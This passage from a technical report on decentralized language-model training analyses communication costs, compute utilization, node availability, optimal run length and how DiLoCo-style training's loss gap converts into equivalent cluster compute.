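This method is robust because nodes don't need direct connections to one another and one broken link doesn't interrupt the whole network. But in a network of R nodes, each node uploads one update and downloads R − 1, so the download grows with the number of nodes.

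Covenant-72B's compression ratio of 146 overstates the saving in incoming traffic. A participant that downloads 17 of its updates receives 3.7 bits per parameter in total. It would receive about 60 in a ring with 32-bit numbers, so its incoming traffic falls by a factor of about 16.

Downloading every update at 0.22 bits per parameter loses its advantage over an 8-bit ring once the network has more than 73 nodes. Each link in the ring carries just under 16 bits per parameter regardless of the number of nodes, but the download traffic grows with every node added. At 1,000 nodes, each node would receive 219 bits per parameter, almost 14 times the traffic of the ring.

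A ring is also only as fast as its slowest link, and if one node fails during the exchange, the others may have to start again. While training INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect ran a background program that measured the bandwidth between nodes and looked for the node order that made the slowest link as fast as possible. Even so, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a fast connection could slow down at random and hold up the whole ring.

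A server could also add up the updates and send every node a single result. This keeps the download constant, but the sum of many sparse updates is no longer sparse. If 100 nodes each send one value in 64 and choose their positions independently, about 79% of the positions in the sum are non-zero. Each node would then download almost a full model's worth of numbers.

### Timings from completed runs

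The INTELLECT-1 nodes, each with eight H100s, trained for about 38 minutes (100 inner steps) between exchanges. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, an exchange took between one and seven minutes, and utilization was 96% with all nodes in the United States and 83% with nodes on several continents. Sarfi and colleagues cite an average of 8.3 minutes for the global exchanges, which gives a utilization of 82%.

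The ring formula is a useful check on these times. With 14 nodes, 10 billion parameters and 8-bit numbers, each node sends about 149 gigabits. Jaghouar and colleagues list links of between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second, so the exchange should take between 37 seconds and 5 minutes. An exchange of 8.3 minutes means the ring averaged only about 300 megabits per second, less than the slowest link listed. An estimate based on rated link speeds would therefore have been too short.

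An earlier experiment by Prime Intellect, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), used four workers, a model of 1.1 billion parameters and 500 inner steps. Averaging took 6.9% of the training time. The fastest worker lost additional time waiting for the others to finish their steps, although all the workers had the same type of chip.

For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues report rounds of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, which makes

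20 ÷ (20 + 1.17) ≈ **94.5%**

Each participant had at least eight B200 chips and took 30 inner steps per round. The model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1's, but the nodes spent about a seventh as long waiting for communication.

These 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the same report's assumption that no node downloaded faster than 500 megabits per second or uploaded faster than 110. An update for 72 billion parameters at 0.22 bits each is about 16 gigabits, and an average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Downloading 17 updates at 500 megabits per second would take about nine minutes, and uploading one at 110 would take more than two. Even with the best possible coding of positions, the downloads would take six minutes.

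The downloads would take 67 seconds if the limits were eight times higher. The limits would be that high if the figures were in megabytes instead of megabits, or if they applied to each chip, since a node has eight chips and each holds an eighth of the model. The two papers on the method support neither explanation. Lidin and colleagues give the limits per node and in megabits, and Sarfi and colleagues describe them as the highest speeds that a single test node reached.

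Sarfi and colleagues also report 12 seconds of communication for an 8-billion-parameter model under the same limits. With Covenant-72B's compression, the upload alone would take 16 seconds, so the discrepancy appears in more than one run.

The 70 seconds is a clock measurement, so it is probably more reliable than the bandwidth figure. It is evidence that a network of about 20 well-equipped nodes reached 94.5% utilization, but not that 500 megabits per second is enough to do so. A literal limit of 500 megabits per second would hold utilization below 70%.

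A simulation in Sarfi and colleagues' paper gives utilization above 95% at 1 gigabit per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 nodes of eight B200s. It assumes 4,500 teraFLOP/s per chip, the B200's sparse 16-bit rating. At the dense rating, the nodes would compute half as fast, so each round would last longer and the share of time lost to waiting would be roughly half as large. Using the sparse rating, a common mistake, therefore makes utilization look too low in this simulation.

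### Training during the transfer

A node can also avoid waiting by continuing to train while it transfers data. If it could train throughout the transfer, a round would last as long as the computing or the transfer, whichever took longer, and utilization would be 100% whenever the transfer took less time than the computing.

The next inner steps should start from the new average, but it hasn't arrived yet. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), a later version of DiLoCo by Douillard and colleagues, addresses this by dividing the model into groups of layers and exchanging one group at a time, at different points in the round. The replica also keeps training with its own version of a group's layers while their average is on its way, then blends the two when the average arrives.

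Dividing the exchange into parts reduces the peak load on the link but not the total amount of data. Sarfi and colleagues combined this method with SparseLoCo by splitting a model into three parts, which cut the largest single transfer from 35 megabytes to 12 and left the total unchanged. If the nodes still stop for each part, they wait just as long. Charles and colleagues explain that the time saving comes from overlapping communication with computation, which can remove the communication term from the round time when computation takes longer than communication.

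Streaming DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than data parallelism. In one simulation of a very large model, it came close to 100% utilization at 4 gigabits per second when it also used 4-bit numbers, while data parallelism needed 1,000. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tests a more recent variant and gives simulated figures for a 5-billion-parameter model in two data centres. With one-second steps, data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second for 95% utilization, the new variant needs 3.3, and the same variant with 4-bit numbers needs 0.84. With five-second steps, the last figure drops to 0.17.

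Koneputugodage and colleagues overlap the exchange differently. In the version of their method with the least waiting, each worker starts the next round from its own latest weights while the average of everyone's weights is still in transit. When the average arrives, the worker applies its next set of changes to it. In their simulator, with 100 inner steps, this raised utilization from 36% to 56% at 100 megabits per second and from 53% to 100% at 200. Utilization reaches 100% at 200 megabits per second because the transfer takes only as long as about 90 inner steps, so it finishes before the computing does. Training on a trillion tokens at that speed would take 16 weeks instead of 29.

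Overlapping communication with computing makes training noisier, because the replicas temporarily work from weights that differ or are out of date. Nodes also still have to wait if the transfer takes longer than the computing. If it takes twice as long, a node spends half its time waiting.

INTELLECT-1 spent 38 minutes computing between exchanges and about 7 minutes communicating in each one. Epoch AI expects that overlapping the two would have allowed a model two to three times larger on the same links. The model could have been five times larger if the computing time had stayed the same, but developers would train a larger model on a larger cluster, which shortens the computing time between exchanges.

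### The running example at 1 Gbit/s

Suppose the 100 nodes use Covenant-72B's compression and download one another's updates, with no overlap. Each update is 35 × 10⁹ × 14 ÷ 64 bits, or 7.7 gigabits. Each node uploads its own update in 7.7 seconds and downloads the other 99 in 758 seconds, so it waits about 766 seconds, or almost 13 minutes, per round.

The table compares this with an 8-bit ring, which takes 554 seconds.

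| Inner steps (H) | Compute time per round | Utilization, downloading all updates | Utilization, 8-bit ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 minutes | 51% | 59% |
| 100 | 44 minutes | 78% | 83% |
| 300 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 91% | 93% |

With 100 nodes, the simpler compression in a ring gives higher utilization in every row. But the ring figures assume that all 100 nodes stay connected in one circle and that every link maintains its full speed, which INTELLECT-1 had trouble with on 14 nodes. Downloading the updates from storage is the safer assumption for a large network on the public internet, although each node still needs a full gigabit per second for almost 13 minutes at a time.

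Covenant-72B used 30 inner steps and reached 94.5%, but the same setting gives only 51% here, mainly because there are 99 updates to download instead of about 17. Builders could cap the number of nodes contributing to each round, as Covenant AI did at 20, but the remaining nodes' work would then be wasted.

Bandwidth matters as much as H. At 300 inner steps, utilization would fall from 91% to 51% with links of 100 megabits per second and rise to 99% with links of 10 gigabits per second. Overlapping communication with computation could help even more. With only 30 inner steps, a node computes for 796 seconds and communicates for 766, so in principle it could complete the whole exchange while computing.

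The estimate uses 300 inner steps without overlap, which gives a compute utilization of 91%. Over 100 days, the nodes complete about 990 rounds. Together with the MFU of 40%, the nominal training compute becomes

6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP × 0.40 × 0.91 ≈ **2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is enough to train the model on 11.9 trillion tokens, compared with 13.0 trillion if the nodes never had to wait.

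## How many node-days fit into the calendar window

The running example's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP assume that all 100 nodes start on the first day, stay until the last and never break down. That would be 10,000 node-days, where a node-day is 24 hours of training by one node. A network whose members come and go delivers fewer, so an estimate should replace nodes × days with a sum over the nodes:

**effective node-days = sum over all nodes of (days present × share of that time working × share of that work counted)**

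A node is present while it is connected and holds a current copy of the model. It is working unless it is restarting or waiting for slower nodes. Compute utilization accounts for time spent on data transfers. A node's work counts if the result enters the shared model. If nodes differ in speed, each term must also include the node's speed relative to a standard node.

At 40% MFU and 91% compute utilization, one effective node-day in the running example is worth 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

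A network's peak node count is a poor guide to its total node-days. A network that grows steadily from 20 nodes to 100 over 100 days provides 6,000 node-days, but multiplying the final count by 100 days gives 10,000, which is two-thirds too high.

Long before language models were trained this way, volunteer computing projects split scientific calculations among the public's computers and had to measure how much of the time each machine was available, what limits its owner set and how long it stayed. *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson, 2011) reports an average availability of 65% for about 800,000 computers. Rented servers with eight H100s should be available more of the time, because their owners pay for idle hours. For a network of home machines, 65% is a sensible starting point, before any deduction for waiting or discarded work.

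### Five losses and how they overlap

| Loss | What happens | Figure that may already include it |
|---|---|---|
| Late joining | A node arrives after the start, or is still downloading the model | A node count averaged over the run |
| Departure | A node leaves before the end | A node count averaged over the run |
| Failure and restart | A node stops, loses unfinished work and has to catch up | MFU calculated over total running time |
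| Waiting for slow nodes | A node has finished its steps and idles until the others have too | Compute utilization taken from the length of whole rounds |
| Discarded work | The network rejects or ignores a node's result | A token count limited to accepted updates |

Joining takes time because a new node must download the current weights and the optimizer's running averages, about three numbers per parameter. At 32 bits each, that is 420 GB for the 35-billion-parameter model, which takes 56 minutes on a link of 1 gigabit per second. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes the rules of Node-0, a run in which Pluralis Research trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Nodes shared the model with newcomers only during the first tenth of each round, and a newcomer that had not finished downloading within five rounds had to start again, so a node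 on a slow link could be online for hours and contribute nothing.

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of decentralized training, notes that unstable machines cause repeated computation and leave nodes waiting for one another. Longer rounds save communication time because nodes exchange less often, but they increase the time lost to each failure. With 300 inner steps, a node that fails while computing loses an average of 66 minutes of work. After the repair, it downloads the model for 56 minutes and then waits an average of 73 minutes for the next round to begin. That is more than three hours in addition to the repair, or 1.4% of the node's time if it fails every ten days. With 30 inner steps, the same failure would lose the node about an hour and a quarter.

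Open networks also have to check the work they receive, because a participant can try to get credit by sending random gradients, which, as Snewin points out, take less compute to produce than correct ones. Checking uses compute even when everybody is honest. If two nodes process every batch for comparison, only half of the work counts toward training. If checkers repeat 5% of the work, about 95% counts. Networks also drop valid work that arrives late or exceeds a limit, such as the cap of 20 contributors per round in Covenant-72B.

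A node's time can also count only partially. When a Node-0 node dropped out during an exchange, the others carried on and averaged only the parts of the gradient that the remaining nodes were handling. In some exchanges, a node averaged with only a tenth of its peers. Failures were too frequent to repeat every affected exchange, so the network kept these partial averages and averaged some of the weights every five steps to bring the drifting copies closer together. It removed nodes that failed two exchanges in a row.

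To avoid deducting a loss twice, an estimator can assign each hour of a node's day to exactly one category: absent, restarting, waiting for slow nodes, exchanging data or computing. The categories must add up to 24 hours, and discarded work is then a share of the computing hours. The usual mistake is to deduct the wait for slower nodes separately when the logged communication time already includes it. The logged time includes the wait if it runs from when a node finishes its own steps until the average arrives.

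### Part-time volunteers in 2021

*Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeDLOC, an early system for training on volunteers' machines, which come and go. Each machine adds up gradients at its own pace until the network has processed a very large batch, and then the machines average their gradients and take one step together. A slow machine contributes fewer examples but does not delay the rest. A machine that missed a step downloads the latest weights from one that is up to date. Because every update uses a full batch and current weights, the result is mathematically the same as large-batch training in a data centre.

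In one test, the network had 16 machines with slow and unequal connections, four helpers without GPUs that only averaged gradients, and eight extra machines that alternated between eight hours of training and eight hours off. It trained at 74% of the speed of 16 machines with fast connections. The eight part-time machines supplied as many hours as four full-time ones, so this network had 25% more machine-time for training than the faster one. Node-days measure how long machines work, so the estimate still has to account for slow connections through compute utilization.

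Diskin and colleagues then recruited 40 volunteers to train sahajBERT, a small language model for Bengali. The volunteers contributed 91 devices over eight days, but usually only 15 to 35 were active at once, depending on the time of day. All 91 devices running for eight days would have given 728 device-days, but the number active at once implies only 120 to 280, or 16% to 38% of that. Half the devices contributed no more than about a day and a half of GPU time. An estimate based on the list of participants would have overstated the run's device-days by a factor of three to six, a larger error than any plausible mistake about MFU.

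Failures also disrupted more exchanges as the network grew. If each node has a 1% chance of failing during an exchange, all of them succeed 90% of the time in a network of ten but only 37% in a network of 100. In experiments with several hundred volunteers, Diskin and colleagues found that at least one participant had network trouble in most steps. They therefore had the machines average in small groups that changed after each exchange, so a failure affected only one group.

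### The slowest node sets the pace

A standard DiLoCo round lasts until the slowest replica has finished its inner steps. If four nodes need 40, 40, 50 and 80 minutes for 100 steps, the round takes 80 minutes, ignoring communication.

| Rule | Length of a round | Steps per hour, all nodes | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four take 100 steps | 80 minutes | 300 | 66% |
| Only the three fastest take part | 50 minutes | 360 | 87% |
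| All four train for 80 minutes | 80 minutes | 495 | 100% |

Excluding the slowest node raises the network's output by 20%. Letting each node take as many steps as it can in a fixed time raises output by 65%. The replicas' parameters then change by different amounts from their common starting point, so the average has to give more weight to replicas that processed more text.

Nodes with identical chips still have to wait for stragglers, because round times vary at random and a large network is more likely to contain a straggler. If round times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the slowest of ten nodes takes on average about 8% longer than the mean, and the slowest of 100 takes about 13% longer. The typical node would then spend 7% of its time waiting in the ten-node network and 11% in the 100-node network.

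In Node-0 the differences were much larger. Snewin estimates that a T4, an older data-centre card, needs 0.25 to 0.35 seconds for a batch that an RTX 3090 gaming card processes in 0.04 to 0.07. Coordinating programs sent more batches to the faster machines. At first they also gave new machines priority to measure their speed, which slowed the whole network whenever many slow machines joined and left. Pluralis fixed this by putting new machines at the end of the queue.

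### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by a team at Google, removes the need for all participants to finish a round together. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own replica of the model, and no learner waits for another. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared version of the model on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

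As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange the model in parts and keep training during the transfer. The team split the model into 24 fragments. At every step, the syncer collects one fragment from the learners, averages it and returns the result about two steps later. The syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, which the team set to one in most experiments. It then waits a little longer for others, as long as the exchange still fits into those two steps. The learners keep computing during this extra wait, called the grace window.

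A learner's weight in the average is

**weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)**

with both numbers counted since its last update. A learner that processes twice as many tokens in twice as many steps gets twice the weight, and an absent learner gets none. When it returns after a long absence, it copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, and the others keep training during the transfer.

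To test this, the team simulated a very high failure rate, with each chip breaking down once a year on average. That means one failure every three and a half minutes among 150,000 chips and one every 26 seconds among 1.2 million. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. The baseline was ordinary data parallelism, either in a fixed form or in an elastic one that can continue with fewer chips after pausing for tens of seconds.

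| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, fixed | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners on 1.2 million chips reach the same 88% as a single elastic system on 150,000, because a failure interrupts only the affected learner's eighth of the chips. The team also reports 100% uptime for the eight learners, but uptime is the share of time in which at least part of the system is training, so an estimate of node-days should use the 88%.

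The experiments ran on thousands of real chips and simulated failures by shrinking the batches to match what the breakdowns would have left. With eight learners and 1.2 million simulated chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, the same as with no failures. Elastic data parallelism scored 69.7 with failures and 70.1 without. Differences this small are probably noise, so the higher goodput did not visibly harm the model at this size.

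Another experiment mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips, with four learners on each. (The text and a table caption give different generations for one half.) The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random variation of another 10%. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. When it went ahead after one report without a grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace window, goodput stayed at 100% and the image average recovered to 37.0. The text average was 55.3, compared with 54.4 when the syncer waited for all eight. A network can therefore keep every chip busy and still waste work if most averages contain only one learner's contribution.

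The design also suits machines that are available only part of the time. The team started with four learners and added up to twelve more at intervals, while holding total compute constant. Doubling the learners for half of the compute cut training time to 75% of the baseline, and quadrupling them cut it to 62%. Those are almost exactly the times expected if joining added no overhead. With data parallelism, doubling the machines saved no time because every arrival interrupted the run.

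In a network the size of the running example, chip failures matter little. At one failure per chip per year, 800 chips have about 220 failures in 100 days. If each failure takes a node offline for six hours, the network loses 55 node-days, about half a percent of the total, as long as the other nodes don't wait for the one that failed. Volunteers' machines will go offline far more often, usually because their owners need them or the connection fails, and the Google simulation does not model this.

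### How long a run is worth continuing

The developer chooses the length of the calendar window. Doubling it doubles the node-days, but a developer who starts later can buy better chips and use better methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, calculates where the two effects balance.

Take a fixed deadline D and a fixed budget, and let the compute that a dollar buys grow at a continuous rate g. Hardware bought at time S then delivers, by the deadline, an amount proportional to

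**e^(gS) × (D − S)**

The first factor grows with waiting and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives D − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. Better software and larger budgets are further reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to g:

**T = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)**

Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar of AI hardware grows 1.35× a year, that better algorithms make a given amount of compute go 3× further each year, and that training costs rise 3.5× a year. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The rates sum to 0.30 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.65, so T is 1/2.65 = 0.38 years, or 4.5 months.

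| Assumed growth per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Hardware 1.35×, software 3×, spending 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Hardware 1.35×, software 3×, spending 2.4× | 5.3 months |
| Hardware 1.25×, software 2×, spending 2× | 7.5 months |
| Hardware 1.35×, software 3×, spending 3.5×, with chips added during the run | 6.4 months |
| Hardware 1.35×, software 3×, fixed budget | 8.6 months |

The 2.4× spending rate comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which measured costs since 2016. The third row uses the low end of each published range. The choice of hardware rate hardly matters. Epoch AI also gives a rate of 1.49× a year, for performance per dollar measured in bit-operations, and using it shortens the 4.5 months by only a few days.

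The spending term is doubtful. Part of the 3.5× reflects longer runs rather than larger clusters, so it overstates the benefit of waiting. More importantly, the first three rows assume that developers cannot use new money to add chips to a run already in progress. If they can, they have less reason to delay. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their report in May 2026 and got 10.2 months with the original report's slower growth rates. With current rates, their equation gives 6.4 months. Epoch AI now leaves spending out of its main estimate of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) because developers can add chips mid-run with some engineering effort.

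Decentralized networks routinely add new nodes, so the limits of six to nine months fit them better than the 4.5-month limit. A volunteer network may also be unable to gather more machines by waiting, so a longer run is one of the few ways it can add compute. Improving software is still a reason to keep the run short, because builders largely fix the training recipe at the start.

None of these limits is sharp. Under the simple formula, a run that lasts x times the best length achieves x × e^(1−x) of the maximum, so a run half the best length gets 82% and one twice the best length gets 74%. Sevilla and colleagues point out that uncertainty about future prices and budgets favours shorter runs, and so do breakdowns. They cite Meta's logbook for its OPT models, which records that a cluster of 128 nodes could not train for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair. Their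 argument doesn't cover developers who rent a small part of a cloud provider's capacity. Those developers do better to wait and then train briefly on many more chips.

Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. The trend reaches the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Projected back from May 2027, it gives runs of about seven months in October 2026. If frontier developers train for that long, they are treating 4.5 months as too strict a limit. Decentralized runs have been much shorter, at eight days for sahajBERT and a little over three weeks for Node-0.

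### The running example at 85% presence

A window of 100 days, or 3.3 months, is shorter than every limit in the table. Even if 4.5 months were the true optimum, a 100-day run would achieve 96% of the maximum.

The number of effective node-days is much less certain. Suppose 20 of the 100 nodes join 20 days late and ten leave for good after day 60. Each group costs 400 node-days, which leaves 9,200. The other losses apply one after another to what remains:

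| Loss | Share lost | Node-days left |
|---|---|---|
| Late joining and departures | 8% of 10,000 | 9,200 |
| Failures and restarts | 3% of the remainder | 8,924 |
| Waiting for slow nodes | 3% of the remainder | 8,656 |
| Discarded work | 2% of the remainder | 8,483 |

The total is close to 8,500 node-days, or 85% of the original 10,000. These percentages are assumptions for a network of well-run servers, not measurements. In particular, losing only 3% to slow nodes requires a network that closes each round at a fixed time and doesn't hold it open for the last straggler. The compute becomes

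6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP × 0.40 × 0.91 × 0.85 ≈ **2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

which trains the model on 10.1 trillion tokens. With fewer nodes connected, each one also has fewer updates to download, but this raises compute utilization by only about one percentage point. At the 65% availability that Anderson gives for volunteers' computers, and with no other losses, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

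## Local-equivalent compute: turning a loss gap into FLOP

The running example's 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP are nominal training compute, and a model trained on 100 separate nodes usually learns less per operation than one trained in a single cluster. To measure the difference, one can train the same model both ways on the same number of tokens and compare the losses. The loss gap must then be converted into FLOP, because a loss that is 1% higher could mean that little compute was wasted or a lot.

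### The definition

Let L₁(C) be the loss that one well-connected cluster reaches with compute C. If a decentralized run spends C and ends at a loss of L, its local-equivalent compute is the amount C_local for which

**L₁(C_local) = L**

and its distributed efficiency is **η = C_local ÷ C**. Suppose a network spends 10²² FLOP and its model ends at a loss of 2.50. If a cluster reaches 2.50 with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, η is 0.8 and a fifth of the network's work only made up for the slow links.

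Finding η requires several cluster runs. A run with the same compute as the decentralized one measures the gap in loss, and runs with less compute show how much the cluster needs to match the decentralized model's loss. All of these runs need the same data, tokenizer and evaluation text, because changing any of them can affect the loss more than the slow links do.

The cluster should also train a model of the same shape. Strictly, this means keeping the number of parameters fixed and using fewer tokens, whereas most published curves shrink the model and the data together. For a small loss gap, the two methods give nearly the same answer if the run is close to the best split between parameters and tokens, because moving a little compute from one to the other then hardly changes the loss. They differ for heavily overtrained models, where each extra token lowers the loss so little that the same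 gap corresponds to a larger share of the tokens.

### Why equal compute can teach a model less

DiLoCo's replicas train on different text, so their weights differ by the end of a round. Averaging the weights keeps the changes the replicas share and cancels much of the rest. Some of what cancels is noise, but some is progress that only one replica made. The longer the replicas train separately, the more their weights differ.

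Drift is only part of the explanation. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, point out that replicas with modern optimizers lose something in the first step, before they can drift. AdamW divides each number in the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so averaging before this division gives a different result from averaging after it. An extreme version keeps only the sign of each number. If two replicas calculate gradients of +3 and −1 for the same weight, data parallelism averages them to +1 and moves the weight a full step. Replicas that apply the optimizer first get +1 and −1, which cancel, so the weight doesn't move.

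Each replica also works with a smaller batch than the whole network, so its gradient is noisier. Belilovsky and colleagues divide the squared error of the averaged update, compared with the update that data parallelism would make on average, into two terms:

**error = (systematic difference)² + variance of the averaged update**

They argue that optimizers do best when they spread the noise evenly over all directions, since no single direction then accumulates a large error.

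### The losses measured by Charles and colleagues

The best data for the conversion come from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size with data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, which took 30 inner steps per round. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio for a single cluster, and at each size both methods used the same number of tokens.

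For models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, the team tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size and the size of DiLoCo's outer step separately for each combination. They widened the search range until the best value no longer lay at its edge. Tuning both methods matters because DiLoCo works best with larger batches than data parallelism does, so comparing them at one shared batch size would favour one method. For the models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, the team predicted the settings from the smaller runs.

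The conversion from loss to compute has four steps:

1. The data-parallel losses follow L ∝ P^−0.0953, where P is the number of parameters.
2. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × P × 20P = 120P², so P grows with the square root of compute.
3. The loss is therefore proportional to C^−0.0477.
4. Inverting this gives C ÷ C_local = (decentralized loss ÷ cluster loss)²¹.

Because of the 21st power, a loss that is 1% higher corresponds to 23% more compute. The last two columns of the table show 1 ÷ η, the ratio of the compute DiLoCo used to the compute a cluster would have needed to reach the same loss.

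| Parameters | Data parallelism | Four replicas | Eight replicas | Compute multiple, four | Compute multiple, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 1.51 | 2.23 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
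| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.230 | – | 1.06 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.096 | – | 1.06 | – |

(The paper lists a budget of 70 million tokens for the smallest model. This is probably a misprint for 700 million, since the model's loss is close to what the trend predicts for 20 tokens per parameter.)

The penalty is smaller for larger models. With eight replicas, η rises from 0.45 at 35 million parameters to 0.80 at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI's penalty factor of 1.5 for eight nodes corresponds to an η of about 0.67, near the middle of this range, so it is too pessimistic for a model with billions of parameters.

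With four replicas, the multiple stops improving at 2.4 billion parameters and stays at 1.06. This may be a real limit, or it may be because nobody tuned the two largest models. At 10 billion parameters, two ways of predicting the settings gave one-replica DiLoCo losses of 2.086 and 2.103. That difference is almost three times the 0.006 gap between four replicas and data parallelism, so we can't distinguish the multiple of 1.06 from 1.

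An independent result agrees well with the middle of the table. Belilovsky and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model on a different dataset, also with eight replicas and 30 inner steps. AdamW's loss rose from 2.646 to 2.691. The same conversion gives a multiple of 1.43, compared with 1.42 for the 550-million-parameter model in the table.

### Changing the curve and the baseline

The conversion assumes that loss keeps falling towards zero as models grow. Text is partly unpredictable, so the true curve must level off above zero. Charles and colleagues found that formulas with such a floor predicted the losses at 2.4 billion parameters better than a pure power law. With a floor E, the conversion compares L − E for the two methods instead of L, and the exponent has to be refitted.

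Data parallelism may also be the wrong baseline. DiLoCo with a single replica, which has no slow links, reached a slightly lower loss than data parallelism at every size, probably because its outer step adds a second, slower kind of momentum. A company with one cluster could use the same method, so one-replica DiLoCo is arguably the fair baseline for measuring the effect of slow links.

The next table shows the compute multiples under each assumption. For the two floors, the exponent comes from a curve through the data-parallel losses at 35 million and 10 billion parameters.

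| Case | Power law | Floor of 1.0 | Floor of 1.5 | Power law, one-replica baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters, eight replicas | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2.4 billion, eight replicas | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| 10 billion, four replicas | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

None of the changes overturns the result, though all of them increase the compute penalty for large models. The effect of a floor also grows with model size, because each small improvement takes more compute as the loss curve flattens. A gap of 0.006 in loss would therefore correspond to more compute at 100 billion parameters than at 10 billion.

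Whether η can exceed 1 depends on the baseline. At 2.4 billion parameters, two-replica DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.323, slightly better than data parallelism's 2.326, which gives an η of 1.03. Against one-replica DiLoCo, which reached a loss of 2.317, η is 0.95. Forecasters who want to compare decentralized runs with ordinary industry practice can use the data-parallel baseline, but the resulting η includes a gain from the optimizer that has nothing to do with decentralization.

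The same issue arises with better inner optimizers. In the 512-million-parameter tests by Belilovsky and colleagues, eight replicas using the SOAP optimizer reached a loss of 2.579, well below the 2.646 of a single AdamW cluster. But a single cluster using SOAP reached 2.563, and compared with that baseline, the replicas still needed about 1.14 times as much compute for the same loss.

### Rahman's four factors

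A builder whose network differs from these experiments needs to know which design choices cause the loss. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, builds a simulator that splits distributed efficiency into four factors:

**η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act**

| Factor | What it accounts for | Formula or value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H, sync interval | Replicas take H steps between exchanges | 1 − α × log₁₀(H), with α about 0.05 for 250 billion parameters |
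| η_comp, compression | Compressed updates are inexact | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep, replica count | The network averages the updates of many replicas | 0.15 to 0.90 in the runs modelled |
| η_act, activations | Nodes that share a replica compress what they pass on | 1 if each replica fits on one node, about 0.56 with eight stages |

The coefficient α falls as models grow. At 250 billion parameters and 50 inner steps, η_H is about 0.91, and Rahman estimates that this factor reduces efficiency by 2–10% in most cases. The replica-count factor has the largest effect in most of the modelled runs, and its value for a hundred nodes is extrapolated from far beyond the range of the experiments.

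The last factor applies when a model is too big for one node. Several nodes then form a pipeline. Each holds some of the layers and sends its activations, the intermediate results for the text in progress, to the next. Compressing activations introduces errors that later layers build on. The value of 0.56 is Rahman's conservative case. If the seven boundaries between eight stages have equal effects, each reduces local-equivalent compute by about 8%. The network's replicas also exchange pseudo-gradients, and compressing those may reduce it further. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), for example, applies SparseLoCo's compression separately to each stage.

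Rahman fitted the factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Multiplying them also assumes they are independent, so that compression, for instance, reduces local-equivalent compute by the same proportion whether replicas exchange updates every 15 steps or every 50.

### Testing the sync-interval factor

At H = 1 the logarithm is zero and η_H is 1. Rahman reasons that replicas that synchronize after every step are doing data-parallel training. This is true if they average their gradients before applying the optimizer, but DiLoCo's replicas apply the optimizer first.

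Charles and colleagues tested synchronization intervals of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps, and the 1-step interval gave the worst loss. From 5 steps upwards, the loss rose with the interval, and more slowly for larger models, as Rahman's formula assumes. The 1-step result may be partly due to poor settings, since the team retuned only the size of the outer step and kept the learning rate and batch size from the 30-step runs.

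A cleaner test comes from Belilovsky and colleagues, who removed the outer optimizer and simply averaged the weights after every step. For a model of 178 million parameters with AdamW, the losses were:

| | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 64 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step between averages | 2.880 | 2.932 | 3.157 |
| 30 steps, with DiLoCo's outer optimizer | 2.880 | 2.952 | 3.208 |
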